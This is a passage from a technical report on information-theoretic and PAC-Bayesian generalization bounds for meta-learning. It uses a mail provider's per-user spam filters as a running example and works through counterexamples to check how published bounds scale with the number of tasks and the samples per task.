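For some learners, the provider does not need to estimate the information because it knows an upper limit in advance. Examples are learners that choose among eight candidate vectors and learners that take noisy steps with capped gradients.

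CMI replaces the unknown data with coin flips whose probabilities are known, but $U$ has as many dimensions as before. The provider would have to collect the doubled data set, then repeatedly flip the coins and retrain from scratch on the selected data. With 500 users and 20 messages each, the provider would then have to estimate how much information a 50-dimensional $U$ contains about 10,500 coins jointly.

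### Looking only at the losses

Evaluated CMI, which Hellström and Durisi carried over to meta-learning, measures what the losses on the doubled data set $\tilde Z$, instead of the parameters, reveal about the coin flips. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound on the whole gap is

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(U)-\hat R(U)\big]\Big|\;\le\;\frac1{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde Z}\sqrt{2\,I^{\tilde Z}\big(\Lambda_{ij};A_i,B_{ij}\big)} .$$

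Here $\Lambda_{ij}$ consists of the four losses on the $j$-th pair of samples in both tasks of the $i$-th pair. $A_i$ and $B_{ij}$ are the coins for these tasks and samples, and $I^{\tilde Z}$ is the information for one doubled data set. Because the losses are computed from the models and the doubled data set, they cannot contain more information about the coins than the models do, and they often contain much less. For example, if a meta-learner averages its samples, every coin flip can be recovered from the exact value of $U$, but four zero-one losses usually contain little information about the coins.

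Four verdicts have only 16 possible patterns, so the provider can estimate the information from a small table of frequencies. However, it needs a separate table for each of the 10,000 combinations of $i$ and $j$ in each doubled data set. One training run adds one observation to each table for the data set it uses.

Wen and colleagues reduce the work further by comparing just two losses, the one on a training sample and the one on a test sample from the task that the coin did not select. They use the same sample coins $B_1,\dots,B_m$ for all tasks. If the two samples in a comparison are copy 0 and copy 1, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is the loss on copy 1 minus the loss on copy 0, then

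$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(U)-\hat R(U)\big]\Big|\;\le\;\frac1{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sqrt{2\,I(\Delta_{ij};B_j)} .$$

The coin $B_j$ determines which copy the learner trained on. With right-or-wrong losses, $\Delta_{ij}$ is $-1$, 0 or 1, so the table has six cells. The information is no longer conditioned on a particular doubled data set, so observations from different sets can go into the same table. If the learners also treat all tasks and all samples alike, the 10,000 tables are identical, and a single run supplies 10,000 observations, although they are not independent. This bound is easier to estimate than the evaluated CMI bound, and it is at least as tight because the information in $\Delta_{ij}$ never exceeds the evaluated CMI.

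The test loss represents the new-task risk only if the base learner first trains on the unselected task's own training samples. Wen and colleagues leave this unclear in their formulas by writing the same model $W_i$ for the selected task and its twin.

Estimates from frequency tables also tend to be too high when observations are scarce. For a learner with no gap and 100 independent comparisons, chance differences between the two columns make the estimated information about 0.01 instead of zero, which gives a bound of about 0.13.

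### When the training loss is zero

For learners that make no mistakes on their training data, Wen and colleagues prove an exact formula in place of a bound. The loss has to be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The argument is short:

1. The loss on the training copy is always 0, so $\Delta_{ij}$ depends only on the test copy.
2. If $B_j=0$, the test copy is copy 1, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is 1 when the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise.
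3. If $B_j=1$, the test copy is copy 0, and $\Delta_{ij}$ is $-1$ when the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise.
4. By symmetry, the probability $r_{ij}$ of a wrong answer is the same in both cases.
5. With probability $r_{ij}$ the observer therefore sees a nonzero value, whose sign gives away the coin flip. That is worth $\log 2$ nats. Otherwise the observer sees 0, which is equally likely for both sides of the coin and reveals nothing.

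So $I(\Delta_{ij};B_j)=r_{ij}\log2$, and averaging over all comparisons gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R(U)]=\frac1{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{I(\Delta_{ij};B_j)}{\log 2} .$$

Measured in bits, the average information equals the new-task error. Hellström and Durisi had earlier bounded the risk in this case by four times the average evaluated CMI. If the new-task error is 5%, the information is 0.035 nats and the equality gives exactly 0.05, whereas the square-root bound above gives 0.26. Another bound by Wen and colleagues, meant for small training losses, gives 0.10.

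Estimating the information is no easier than measuring the error. The provider has to count how often the models are wrong on test samples from unselected tasks, which already gives the error rate. Multiplying this rate by $\log2$ gives the information, and dividing by $\log2$ to compute the bound gives the same error rate back.

The same holds when the learner does make training mistakes. Let $a$ be the probability that the test sample is wrong and the training sample right, and $b$ the probability of the reverse. Then

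$$I(\Delta_{ij};B_j)=(a+b)\Big[\log2-h\Big(\frac{a}{a+b}\Big)\Big],$$

where $h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, and the gap is simply $a-b$. With a training error of 5% and a new-task error of 15%, and with the two kinds of mistake independent of each other, $a$ is 0.1425 and $b$ is 0.0425. The bound is 0.24. Anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ well enough to calculate it can subtract them and get the true gap, 0.10.

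The identity is still useful in theory because it turns any upper bound on the information that someone can prove without test data into an equally tight bound on the error. For example, a proof that each comparison reveals at most 0.007 nats would guarantee an error of at most about 1%.

Wen and colleagues estimated the loss-based bounds on artificial clusters of points, on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where they fine-tuned a large pretrained network. Both the bounds and the gap shrink as the amount of data grows. The bounds for small training losses are closest to the gap, and the square-root bound is closer than Hellström and Durisi's earlier bound. However, the experiments provide little evidence about learning from tasks, because each class counts as a task. All samples in such a task share one label, so a base learner that repeats the label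 it has seen would never be wrong on a new task. MNIST and CIFAR-10 also have only ten classes each, so a doubled data set made of different classes leaves at most five for training.

### Measuring the gradients

For noisy training there is a cheaper way, because the provider can watch the information accumulate step by step. The bound of Chen and colleagues for their noisy version of MAML is

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(U)-\hat R(U)\big]\Big|\;\le\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,m_{\mathrm{va}}}}\sqrt{\epsilon_U+\epsilon_W} ,$$

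where $\epsilon_U$ adds up the contributions of the meta-learner's steps and $\epsilon_W$ those of the base learners' steps. Each contribution is proportional to the squared gradient incoherence between a whole batch and its training part. The provider can calculate this from data that are already in the batch, and needs neither twins nor new users. Chen and colleagues simulated the base learners' steps ten times at each step of the meta-learner and averaged the results.

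They compared three versions of the bound in 2021, one with a fixed cap on the gradient's length, one with the measured length, and one with the incoherence. The first test problem was to estimate the centre of a two-dimensional cloud of points from 16 samples, after training on 20,000 such clouds, with squared distance as the loss. The second was Omniglot, where each task is to tell five handwritten characters apart. The table gives the last values they report for each way of splitting the 16 samples.

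| Problem | Training / validation samples | Observed gap | Fixed cap | Measured length | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point clouds | 15 / 1 | 0.167 | 163.8 | 39.7 | 0.55 |
| Point clouds | 8 / 8 | 0.158 | 58.1 | 14.0 | 0.74 |
| Point clouds | 1 / 15 | 0.192 | 41.7 | 10.4 | 2.15 |
| Omniglot | 15 / 1 | 0.042 | 28.0 | 1.69 | 0.58 |
| Omniglot | 8 / 8 | 0.017 | 14.4 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Omniglot | 1 / 15 | 0.033 | 137.7 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

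The incoherence bound is between 3 and 31 times the observed gap. Chen and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds in most situations, which is true compared with a fixed cap. Compared with the measured length, it is at most 73 times tighter on the point clouds and less than three times tighter on Omniglot. They attribute the small improvement on Omniglot to batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network.

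On Omniglot, the bound was smallest for the even split, which also had the smallest observed gap and the best accuracy on new tasks, so the bound could help a designer choose a split. It is a poor guide to when to stop training, because every step adds to the sum in the bound. For the even split, the bound rose from 0.11 to 0.28 during training, while the observed gap moved between 0.0002 and 0.04 with no clear trend. With the same gradients, dividing the noise variance by 100 would make the bound ten times as large.

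None of these figures is a guarantee, because the theorem averages over all training sets and the experiment follows training on only one. For the point clouds, Chen and colleagues derived the parameter $\sigma$ from an environment they had built themselves, which the mail provider could not do. The theorem also assumes that the tasks are independent, but on Omniglot they count every choice of five out of 1,200 characters as a task. This gives about $2\times10^{13}$ tasks made from at most 24,000 images, and at most 240 of these tasks can have no characters in common.

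Wen and colleagues replace the incoherence with the covariance of the gradients:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(U)-\hat R(U)\big]\Big|\;\le\;\frac1{\sqrt{nm}}\sqrt{\sum_t\frac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{\eta_t^2}{\gamma_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Sigma_t]\Big)} .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta_t$ the step size, $\gamma_t^2$ the noise variance, and $\Sigma_t$ the covariance of the step's gradients over different training sets and batches. As with the incoherence, a large gradient adds nothing if it is the same for every data set. The formula is hard to compute, because for 32 tasks and a network with 100,000 weights the matrix $\Sigma_t$ has about $10^{13}$ entries. The inequality $\log\det(I+M)\le\operatorname{tr}M$ avoids the matrix and leaves only the total variance of the gradients, but it makes the bound larger. A provider with one training set would again have to estimate that variance from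 its own batches. Wen and colleagues focused their experiments on the loss-based bounds, citing computational feasibility.

### What a certificate takes

For a PAC-Bayesian bound, the provider fixes the hyper-prior and $\delta$ in advance, trains, and then needs the divergences and the average loss of randomized models. The divergences are easy if all the distributions are normal. Suppose the posterior gives weight $k$ the mean $a_k$ and the variance $v_k$, and the prior gives it the mean $b_k$ and the variance $s_k$. Then

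$$D(Q\Vert P)=\frac12\sum_k\Big[\frac{v_k+(a_k-b_k)^2}{s_k}-1+\log\frac{s_k}{v_k}\Big],$$

which takes one pass through the weights. This convenience is the main reason for using normal distributions.

The average loss has no such formula for a neural network, so the provider has to estimate it by sampling. Each draw consists of a prior from the hyper-posterior and a model for each of the 500 users. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is at most 0.15 above the mean of 100 draws with probability 0.99, and at most 0.05 above the mean of 1,000 draws. The result is still a guarantee if the provider adds this margin to the bound and 0.01 to the failure probability, but 1,000 draws require evaluating half a million models.

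A stricter reading of the theorems requires more computation. The base learner's posterior may depend on the prior it receives, so the provider would have to retrain every user's filter for each prior it draws. In practice, Amit and Meir, like Zakerinia and colleagues, optimize one posterior per task alongside the hyper-posterior. This simplification hardly matters when the hyper-posterior is very narrow, because the priors drawn from it are then nearly the same.

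Rothfuss and colleagues' formula for the best hyper-posterior requires $\log Z_\beta(S_i,P)$, the logarithm of an average over models drawn from the prior. Suppose one filter in a thousand drawn from the prior fits a user's 20 messages, and the others contribute almost nothing to the average. A sample of 100 filters then contains none of the good ones about nine times out of ten, which makes the estimate far too low. The errors are conservative on average, since a low estimate of $Z_\beta$ raises the bound.

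Sampling from that hyper-posterior is also difficult. The bound holds for every hyper-posterior, so a provider may use an approximation if it can calculate the approximation's divergence from the hyper-prior. Approximate samplers usually return a few priors without a density. A discrete distribution over those priors has infinite divergence from any continuous hyper-prior, which makes the bound vacuous.

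Using a randomized network also takes more memory and computation. The provider has to store a mean and a variance for every weight, which doubles the memory, and draw new weights for each message or each network it deploys.

In 2024, Zakerinia and colleagues compared the values of several bounds on an artificial problem designed by Rothfuss and colleagues. In each task, the base learner gets 5 samples and must separate two classes of points in the plane with a straight line. The line's coefficients vary across tasks around a common mean with standard deviation 3. The meta-learner learns a normal hyper-posterior over the prior's centre. The bound of Zakerinia and colleagues, including the training loss, is non-vacuous with 10 training tasks. The bounds of Pentina and Lampert, Amit and Meir, Rothfuss and colleagues, Rezazadeh, and Guan and Lu are all vacuous below 20 tasks.

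The advantage is modest in absolute terms. For $\delta=0.1$, the bound of Zakerinia and colleagues adds at least 0.80 to the training loss with 10 tasks of 5 samples each, even if every divergence is zero. The bound needs about 30 tasks before it can certify an error below 0.5, the error of random guessing between two classes.

### Training on the bound

A bound can be useful as a training objective even when its value is vacuous. Zakerinia and colleagues tested several objectives on two benchmarks that Amit and Meir had built from MNIST. Each task has its own shuffle of 200 of the image's pixels in one benchmark and its own permutation of the ten labels in the other. The system trains on 10 tasks with 600 images each, then learns 20 new tasks from 100 images each. The table gives the error on the new tasks.

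| Training objective | Shuffled pixels | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Each task on its own | 28.9% | 19.6% |
| Amit and Meir | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Rezazadeh | 11.2% | 90.1% |
| Guan and Lu | 20.5% | 89.9% |
| Zakerinia and colleagues, same start and prior | 10.1% | 15.5% |
| Zakerinia and colleagues, separate start and prior | 9.9% | 7.9% |

Guessing among ten labels gives an error of 90%. Zakerinia and colleagues explain that with little data, the penalties in those two objectives are so large that the optimizer mostly reduces them and hardly fits the images.

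The drop from 13.7% to 7.9% comes from the separate starting point, not from a tighter bound. When one distribution serves both roles, the new objective has an error of 15.5%, no better than Amit and Meir's objective.

The error rates in the experiment are a poor guide to how tight the bound is, as a calculation from the experiment's settings shows. For each network weight, the meta-learner learns four numbers: a mean and a log-variance for the starting point, and the same for the prior. The meta-prior for these numbers has a scale of 100 and the meta-posterior a scale of 0.001. Narrowing the distribution this much adds at least 5 nats per number to the penalty, or 21 per weight, even if the means never move. With 10 tasks, the environment term is then larger than the square root of the number of weights, so for a network with 10,000 weights the bound on the error rate is above 100, though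 an error rate cannot exceed 1. Both scales are fixed, so this part of the penalty is constant. The optimizer cannot reduce it but still gets useful guidance from the rest.

The training also departs from the theorem by using cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, where the theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, and by estimating the averages from a single random draw. These departures would not invalidate a certificate that the provider calculates afterwards with the classification error, because the theorem covers every posterior, however the learner found it. The table instead reports errors measured on test data. Comparisons with older figures also need care because Zakerinia and colleagues found and fixed a mistake in the original code for computing the divergences, and later papers had inherited that mistake.

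The September 2026 paper *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems* computes its bound with exact formulas instead of random draws. Each task is a system whose next state is a fixed matrix times its current state, plus noise, and the learner has to find the matrix from a short recording. The posterior, the average squared loss and the divergence all have exact formulas because the prior over matrices is normal and the learner treats the noise as normal.

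In one dimension, the matrix is a single number. Suppose the learned prior for it has mean 0.8 and variance 0.04, the noise has variance 1, and the squared states in the recording add up to 25. If the estimate from the recording alone is 1.0, the posterior has mean 0.9 and variance 0.02, and the divergence is 0.22. The learner calculates the posterior and the divergence directly, without any gradient steps for the new task.

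Although the formulas are exact, the minimized training objective is not an upper bound on the error for the next system. The states in a recording depend on one another, so the usual theorems for independent samples do not apply. The paper on dynamical systems develops a PAC-Bayesian analysis for dependent data, but its training objective, fit plus divergence, is a simplification that the analysis only motivates. The paper also learns a single prior, without a hyper-prior or hyper-posterior, so the objective has no term for how far the training systems have moved that prior. The minimized value measures how well the prior suits the training systems.

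## How the bounds shrink with more tasks and more data per task

Suppose the mail provider can afford more labels. It can pay its 500 users to mark more messages or recruit new users. The better choice depends on how a bound shrinks as $m$ and $n$ grow, and published papers disagree about this. Chen and colleagues write that if the number of tasks stays constant while $m$ goes to infinity, "the whole bound will converge to zero". Zakerinia and colleagues write that more data from the observed tasks "does not provide new information" about future tasks.

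### One step or two

A two-step bound, such as Jose and Simeone's, adds separate terms for environment-level and task-level error, and only the task term shrinks as the 500 users mark more messages. In Hellström and Durisi's high-probability two-step bound, the environment term even grows, because it contains $\log(m\sqrt n/\delta)$. With 500 tasks, $\delta=0.05$ and divergences of zero, it rises from 0.38 at $m=20$ samples per task to 0.56 at a million. They trace this growth to a proof step that handles each sample position separately, and show that reordering the steps removes the $m$.

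A one-step bound compares the new-task risk with the meta-training loss directly. For joint training, Chen and colleagues obtain

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(U)-\hat R(U)\big]\Big|\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,(J_U+J_W)}{nm}}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2J_U}{nm}}+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2J_W}{nm}} .$$

Here $J_U=I(U;S_{1:n})$ is the information the meta-parameter reveals about the training data, and $J_W=\sum_i I(W_i;S_i\mid U)$ is the information the single-task models add. The bound now divides $J_U$ by $nm$ instead of $n$. For the provider that picks $U$ from eight candidate vectors, this lowers the environment term from 0.046 to 0.010. Hellström and Durisi, and Wen and colleagues, derive one-step bounds with the same factor. Wen and colleagues call the slower rate of two-step bounds undesirable. If the faster rate were right, a provider could eliminate environment-level error without adding new users.

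### A test with one training task

A small example, which anyone can check by hand, shows that the faster rate cannot hold in general.

1. The meta-parameter $U$ is 0 or 1. The base learner ignores its data and returns $W=U$.
2. Each task comes with two independent fair coin flips, one for each value of $U$. A value's flip decides whether it has loss 0 on every sample of that task or loss 1 on every sample.
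3. There is one training task with $m$ samples. A single sample already shows both losses. The meta-learner picks the value with the lower loss and flips a coin if they are equal.
4. The meta-training loss is 1 only if both values have loss 1, so it averages $\tfrac14$. A new task has new coin flips, which know nothing of the meta-learner's choice, so the new-task risk is $\tfrac12$. The gap is 0.25 for every $m$.
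5. In half of all cases the data determine $U$, and in the other half $U$ is a fair coin flip. So $I(U;S)=\log2-\tfrac12\log2\approx0.347$, and $W$ adds nothing to it.

The loss lies between 0 and 1, so $\sigma=\tfrac12$ and the one-step formula gives $0.42/\sqrt m$. That is 0.24 at $m=3$, just below the true gap of 0.25. The two-step formula gives 0.42 for every $m$, because its task term is zero for a base learner that ignores its data.

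The example extends to $n$ training tasks, with the meta-learner picking the value with the lower average loss. The probability of a tie is $p_n=\binom{2n}{n}/4^n$, the gap is $p_n/2$, and the information is $(1-p_n)\log2$.

| Tasks $n$ | Samples per task $m$ | True gap | One-step formula | Two-step formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.17 |
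| 500 | 20 | 0.0126 | 0.0058 | 0.026 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.0126 | 0.0008 | 0.026 |

With the provider's 500 users and 20 messages per user, the one-step formula gives less than half the true gap. The gap is about $0.28/\sqrt n$, so the two-step rate is correct in this environment.

### Samples that share a task

Chen and colleagues make the error in their appendix, when they go from one sample to many. They note that a single loss is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian and conclude that the average over all $nm$ losses is $\sigma/\sqrt{nm}$-sub-Gaussian. That would follow if the losses were independent, but samples from the same task all depend on which task was drawn from the environment, and averaging over them does not remove that randomness.

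For a filter fixed in advance, the effect is easy to write down. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of its expected loss from user to user, and $s^2$ the average variance of its loss within one user's mail. Its average loss on the training data then has variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\tau^2+\frac{s^2}{m}\Big),\qquad\text{not}\qquad\frac{\tau^2+s^2}{nm} .$$

The two are equal for $m>1$ only if $\tau^2=0$, meaning the filter works equally well for every user. Suppose it misclassifies 20% of messages on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across users. With 500 users and 1,000 messages each, the standard deviation of the average loss is 0.0045, while the expression on the right gives 0.0006. The provider has half a million messages but only 500 observations of how users differ.

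Replacing $nm$ with $n$ in the formula restores the sub-Gaussian step but makes the one-step bound much weaker. The term for the information in each base learner's model no longer shrinks with more tasks or more samples. If each model contains 0.9 nats of information about its task's samples, that term alone contributes 0.67 to the bound.

The proof has a separate weak point, which the example avoids because its base learner does not adapt. The proof replaces the fitted models with independent copies, evaluates each copy on a task it was not trained for, and treats the resulting loss as the new-task risk. This usually overestimates the risk, since a filter trained for another user normally does worse than one trained for the current user.

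The split-data bound of Chen and colleagues, which takes the training parts as known, does even worse in the example. One training sample reveals everything about a task, so the validation part adds no information and the bound is exactly zero, while the gap is still 0.25. The bound accounts for the surprise in further samples from the same tasks but not the surprise in new tasks. With 20,000 training tasks, as in their experiment with point clouds, the missing part is small, which may be why the problem did not show up there.

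Wen and colleagues object that the earlier one-step bounds assume, without stating it, that the meta-parameter is independent of the samples, but their own proof contains the same sub-Gaussian step. Their theorem lets one choose how many tasks and samples to group together. Here, taking one sample at a time gives a valid bound of 0.42 for every $m$, while taking all samples together gives $0.42/\sqrt m$, which is not a valid bound. They also prove a proposition that implies the single-sample bound is always the tightest, but at $m=100$ it is ten times as large as the all-sample bound. The proposition would also need independent samples.

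The bounds for noisy training with the factor $1/\sqrt{nm}$ have the same problem. If all samples of a task are identical, a noisy gradient method computes the same gradients for every $m$, so its gap does not depend on $m$. Yet the gradient-covariance bound of Wen and colleagues still falls towards zero as $m$ grows, because the covariance stays the same while the factor $1/\sqrt{nm}$ shrinks.

### The same step in the doubled data set

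Hellström and Durisi start from a one-step bound that does hold in the example. It is the evaluated CMI bound from the previous section, with its task coins $A_i$ and sample coins $B_{ij}$. In the example only the task coin matters, and what the losses reveal depends on the two tasks in the pair:

- With probability $\tfrac18$ the two tasks favour opposite values. The losses then give the task coin away completely, which is worth $\log2$.
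- With probability $\tfrac12$ one task favours a value and the other is a tie. The losses then reveal 0.216 nats.
- In all other cases they reveal nothing.

Averaging $\sqrt{2I}$ over these cases gives 0.48 for every $m$, safely above 0.25.

To compare this bound with earlier ones, Hellström and Durisi relax it to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{nm}\,I\big(W_{\text{all}};A,B\mid\tilde Z\big)} ,$$

where $W_{\text{all}}$ contains the models for both tasks of every pair. The relaxation adds up the information in the single comparisons and bounds the sum by the information about all coins together. This works for independent coins. But the $m$ comparisons within one pair of tasks all involve the same task coin, so the sum counts that coin $m$ times and the total counts it once. In the example the relaxed bound is $0.62/\sqrt m$, which falls below the true gap from $m=7$ on.

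Their one-step bound with high probability,

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\big(D+\log(\sqrt{nm}/\delta)\big)}{nm-1}} ,$$

relies on the same independence. Here $D$ compares the distribution of all losses, given the actual coins, with its average over the coins. In the example $D$ is at most $\log2$, because one task coin decides everything. With $m=100$ and $\delta=0.05$ the bound is therefore at most 0.35. The quantity it bounds, the difference between the loss on the training task and the loss on its twin, equals 1 on three eighths of all draws. Their two-step bounds do not have this problem, because they average the task coins only over tasks.

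### When more data per task does help

Chen and colleagues give a reason, independent of their formula, to expect the gap to vanish. New-task risk is defined with $m$ samples for the new task too. If $m$ is large, the base learner can learn the new task from that task's data and hardly needs $U$, so a poor $U$ does little harm. This argument holds for many learners, and the reply times from the start of the report show which ones.

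As before, the base learner predicts $\alpha$ times the user's own average plus $(1-\alpha)U$. If $U$ is the average over all training data, the expected gap under squared error is

$$\frac{2\alpha}{m}+\frac{2(1-\alpha)^2}{n}\Big(1+\frac1m\Big).$$

The part with $n$ in the denominator is the environment-level error, which is proportional to the square of the weight on $U$. The best weight on the user's own data is $\alpha=m/(m+1)$, which makes this error $2/(nm(m+1))$. It then vanishes as $m$ grows, even if $n$ stays at 1. With a fixed weight of $\alpha=0.2$, it never falls below $1.28/n$, however large $m$ is. The table gives the total gap for only five training users.

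| Samples per task $m$ | $\alpha=m/(m+1)$ | $\alpha=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.096 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.26 |

For this loss, biased regularization belongs in the right-hand column if the provider keeps $\lambda$ fixed, because the pull toward the shared vector is then as strong for a user with 1,000 messages as for one with 20. If the provider lowers $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/m$, the method belongs in the left-hand column. A learned representation usually belongs in the right-hand column, because more messages from user 501 can't recover information that the shared network discards, such as the sender's address.

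Each side of the contradiction is partly right. As Zakerinia and colleagues write, once the meta-learner knows the observed tasks well, more data per task teaches it nothing about how tasks vary. Whether this hurts depends on how much the base learner relies on $U$ when it has many samples, and a valid bound has to reflect that reliance. Dividing by $nm$ instead makes the bound shrink with more data per task for every learner, including one that never looks at its own data.

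### Representations and task diversity

Classical learning theory contains a rate that looks just like the one-step rate, and Hellström and Durisi set out to recover it. The setting is representation learning. The meta-learner picks a representation $h$ from a family $\mathcal H$, the base learner picks a function $f$ from a family $\mathcal F$, and the model is the composition $f\circ h$. Write $C(\cdot)$ for the complexity of a family. As Hellström and Durisi report, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes proved in 2016 a rate of

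$$\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal H)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal F)}{m}},\qquad\text{and Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin in 2020 one of}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal H)}{nm}+\frac{C(\mathcal F)}{m}} .$$

(Both leave out logarithmic factors.) In the later result every one of the $nm$ samples helps to pin down the representation.

The recovery works by counting. Suppose the representation sorts messages into $N$ kinds, and let $d_N$ be the Natarajan dimension of $\mathcal H$, which extends the VC dimension to more than two labels. Once the doubled data set is known, the $j$-th training sample of each of the $2n$ tasks is a fixed input. The representations in $\mathcal H$ can label these $2n$ inputs in at most $\big(\binom N2\frac{2en}{d_N}\big)^{d_N}$ different ways. What the meta-learner reveals about the task coins through these labels cannot exceed the logarithm of that number. The same count for $\mathcal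 F$ uses its VC dimension $d_{VC}$. The two-step bound then becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d_N\log\big(\binom N2\frac{2en}{d_N}\big)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{2d_{VC}\log\frac{2em}{d_{VC}}}{m}} ,$$

which has the rate of 2016. The same counting in the one-step bound puts everything over $nm$ and gives the rate of 2020.

The two-step and one-step bounds can differ greatly. With ten users, 10,000 messages per user, a representation with $N=8$ and $d_N=5$, and filters with $d_{VC}=1$, the two-step bound is 2.4, which is vacuous, and the one-step bound is 0.08. The one-step bound would let the provider certify a representation for the whole population from ten users' data.

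The result of Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin rests on an assumption they call *task diversity*, which says roughly that a representation that serves the training tasks well must also serve the target task well. The bound that Hellström and Durisi state under this assumption has two parameters, $\nu$ and $\epsilon$. It multiplies the part of the error that comes from the learned representation by $1/\nu$, then adds $\epsilon$. The bound also requires both learners to minimize their training loss, and it applies to the excess risk on one fixed target task, which is the gap between the loss on that task and the best achievable loss.

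The diversity assumption is why the bound can depend on the product $nm$. Once the ten users are fixed, their 100,000 messages are independent, so the provider can learn very accurately how well a representation serves those ten. Generalizing from them to other users is usually the obstacle, but the diversity assumption makes this possible, with an added factor of $1/\nu$ in the bound.

The size of $\nu$ depends on the rarest kind of task. Suppose 99 of 100 training users judge mail by its sender and one judges it by its topic. A representation that drops the topic gives the last user an extra error of 30%, but the average extra error over the training users is only 0.3%. A new user who judges by topic would have 100 times that average, so $\nu$ is at most 0.01. If no training user judges by topic, $\nu$ is zero and the bound is vacuous, however many messages the provider has. In the coin-flip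 example, the assumption fails by construction, since a value's loss on the training task does not constrain its loss on any other task.

The provider also cannot check diversity from its own data, because the data contain nothing about the kinds of user it has not met. When tasks are drawn at random from an environment, rare kinds are more likely to appear as the number of tasks $n$ grows, so $n$ still affects whether the diversity assumption holds.

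### Fast rates at low training loss

All the rates so far contain a square root. If the training loss is small, a bound of order $1/n$ can often replace one of order $1/\sqrt n$. Small losses vary less, just as the fraction of heads varies far less for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.01 than for a fair coin. The square-root bounds allow for as much variation as the fair coin has.

The inequality that Maurer proves for a single task already takes this into account. With split data we can apply it to whole tasks. For a distribution over $U$ at divergence $D$ from one fixed in advance, it says that with probability at least $1-\delta$

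$$d(\hat R\,\Vert\,R)\le\frac{D+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n},\qquad d(q\Vert p)=q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} .$$

Here $d(q\Vert p)$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $q$ and $p$. It is at least $2(p-q)^2$, which implies the square-root form. When $q=0$, it equals $-\log(1-p)$, which is at least $p$, so the right-hand side bounds $p$ without a square root. For the provider with 500 users, eight candidate vectors and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.0178. The gap this bound allows depends on the meta-training loss, while the square-root form allows 0.094 in every row.

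| Meta-training loss | Allowance for the gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 |
| 0.05 | 0.052 |
| 0.25 | 0.087 |
| 0.50 | 0.093 |

With 5,000 users and zero loss, the allowance falls from 0.018 to 0.002, while the square-root form falls from 0.094 to 0.032. The denominator is still the number of tasks. Zakerinia and colleagues credit Guan and Lu (2022) and Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023) with fast rates for PAC-Bayesian meta-learning. Guan and Lu extend Maurer's and other inequalities to both levels.

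Hellström and Durisi, and Wen and colleagues, go further and state rates of $1/(nm)$ for learners with zero training loss. A variant of the coin example tests this. In each task, the labels are all 0 or all 1, with equal probability. The representation is one of two constants, and the family $\mathcal F$ contains two functions, one that passes the constant on and one that flips it. The meta-learner sees one task and picks the constant that matches its labels, and the base learner always passes it on. The training loss is zero, but the error rate averaged over new tasks is 50% for every $m$.

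For this learner, the $1/(nm)$ bound of Hellström and Durisi gives 0.11 at $m=1{,}000$ and less for larger $m$. The single-comparison bound from which they derive it gives 1.17, which is valid but vacuous. The zero-loss identity of Wen and colleagues gives exactly 0.5, the correct value. The identity does not shrink as $1/(nm)$, because its factor $1/(nm)$ averages a sum of $nm$ terms, and in this environment each comparison reveals $\tfrac12\log2$ nats for every $m$. Hellström and Durisi themselves criticize earlier work for typically ignoring how the information depends on the amount of data.

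In *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level*, Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif reach a rate of $1/n$, instead of the expected $1/\sqrt n$, without requiring a low training loss. Their bound is on a different quantity, namely how much worse a learned prior is than the best prior when the base learner is the Gibbs algorithm. The faster rate follows from Bernstein's condition, which says that if a choice is only slightly worse than the best one, its losses also differ only slightly from those of the best one. They show that this condition always holds at the level of the environment, even if it fails within the tasks.

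In the reply-time example, a provider that predicts the overall average for everyone has a loss only 0.002 higher when it estimates that average from 500 users than when it knows the average exactly. Its meta-training loss, however, typically differs from its expected value by about 0.07, because some groups of 500 users are harder to predict than others. So 500 users may be enough to choose a good $U$ but too few to estimate accurately how well it will perform.

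Real users also mark different numbers of messages. Zakerinia and Lampert (2025) extend fast rates to that case and find that the proofs for equal sizes do not carry over, partly because the average risk over the training tasks can now count either every user or every message equally. Suppose two users have marked 10 and 990 messages, with equally variable losses. The average loss is as steady as an average of 1,000 messages if every message counts equally, but only as steady as an average of about 40 if every user does, because the first user's 10 messages then carry half the weight.

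## What the bounds say about the risk on a new task

Every bound so far, including the high-probability ones, concerns $R(U)$, the risk averaged over all the tasks that the environment might produce next. The $\delta$ in the high-probability bounds covers the chance that the provider signed up an unrepresentative set of 500 users, not the chance that user 501 is unusual.

Suppose such a bound shows that the new-task risk is at most 0.10. By Markov's inequality, at most 20% of new users can have a filter with a risk of 0.5 or more, and at most 10% can have one that is always wrong. The 20% limit cannot be lowered without further information, because a method that serves 80% of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest has an average risk of exactly 0.10.

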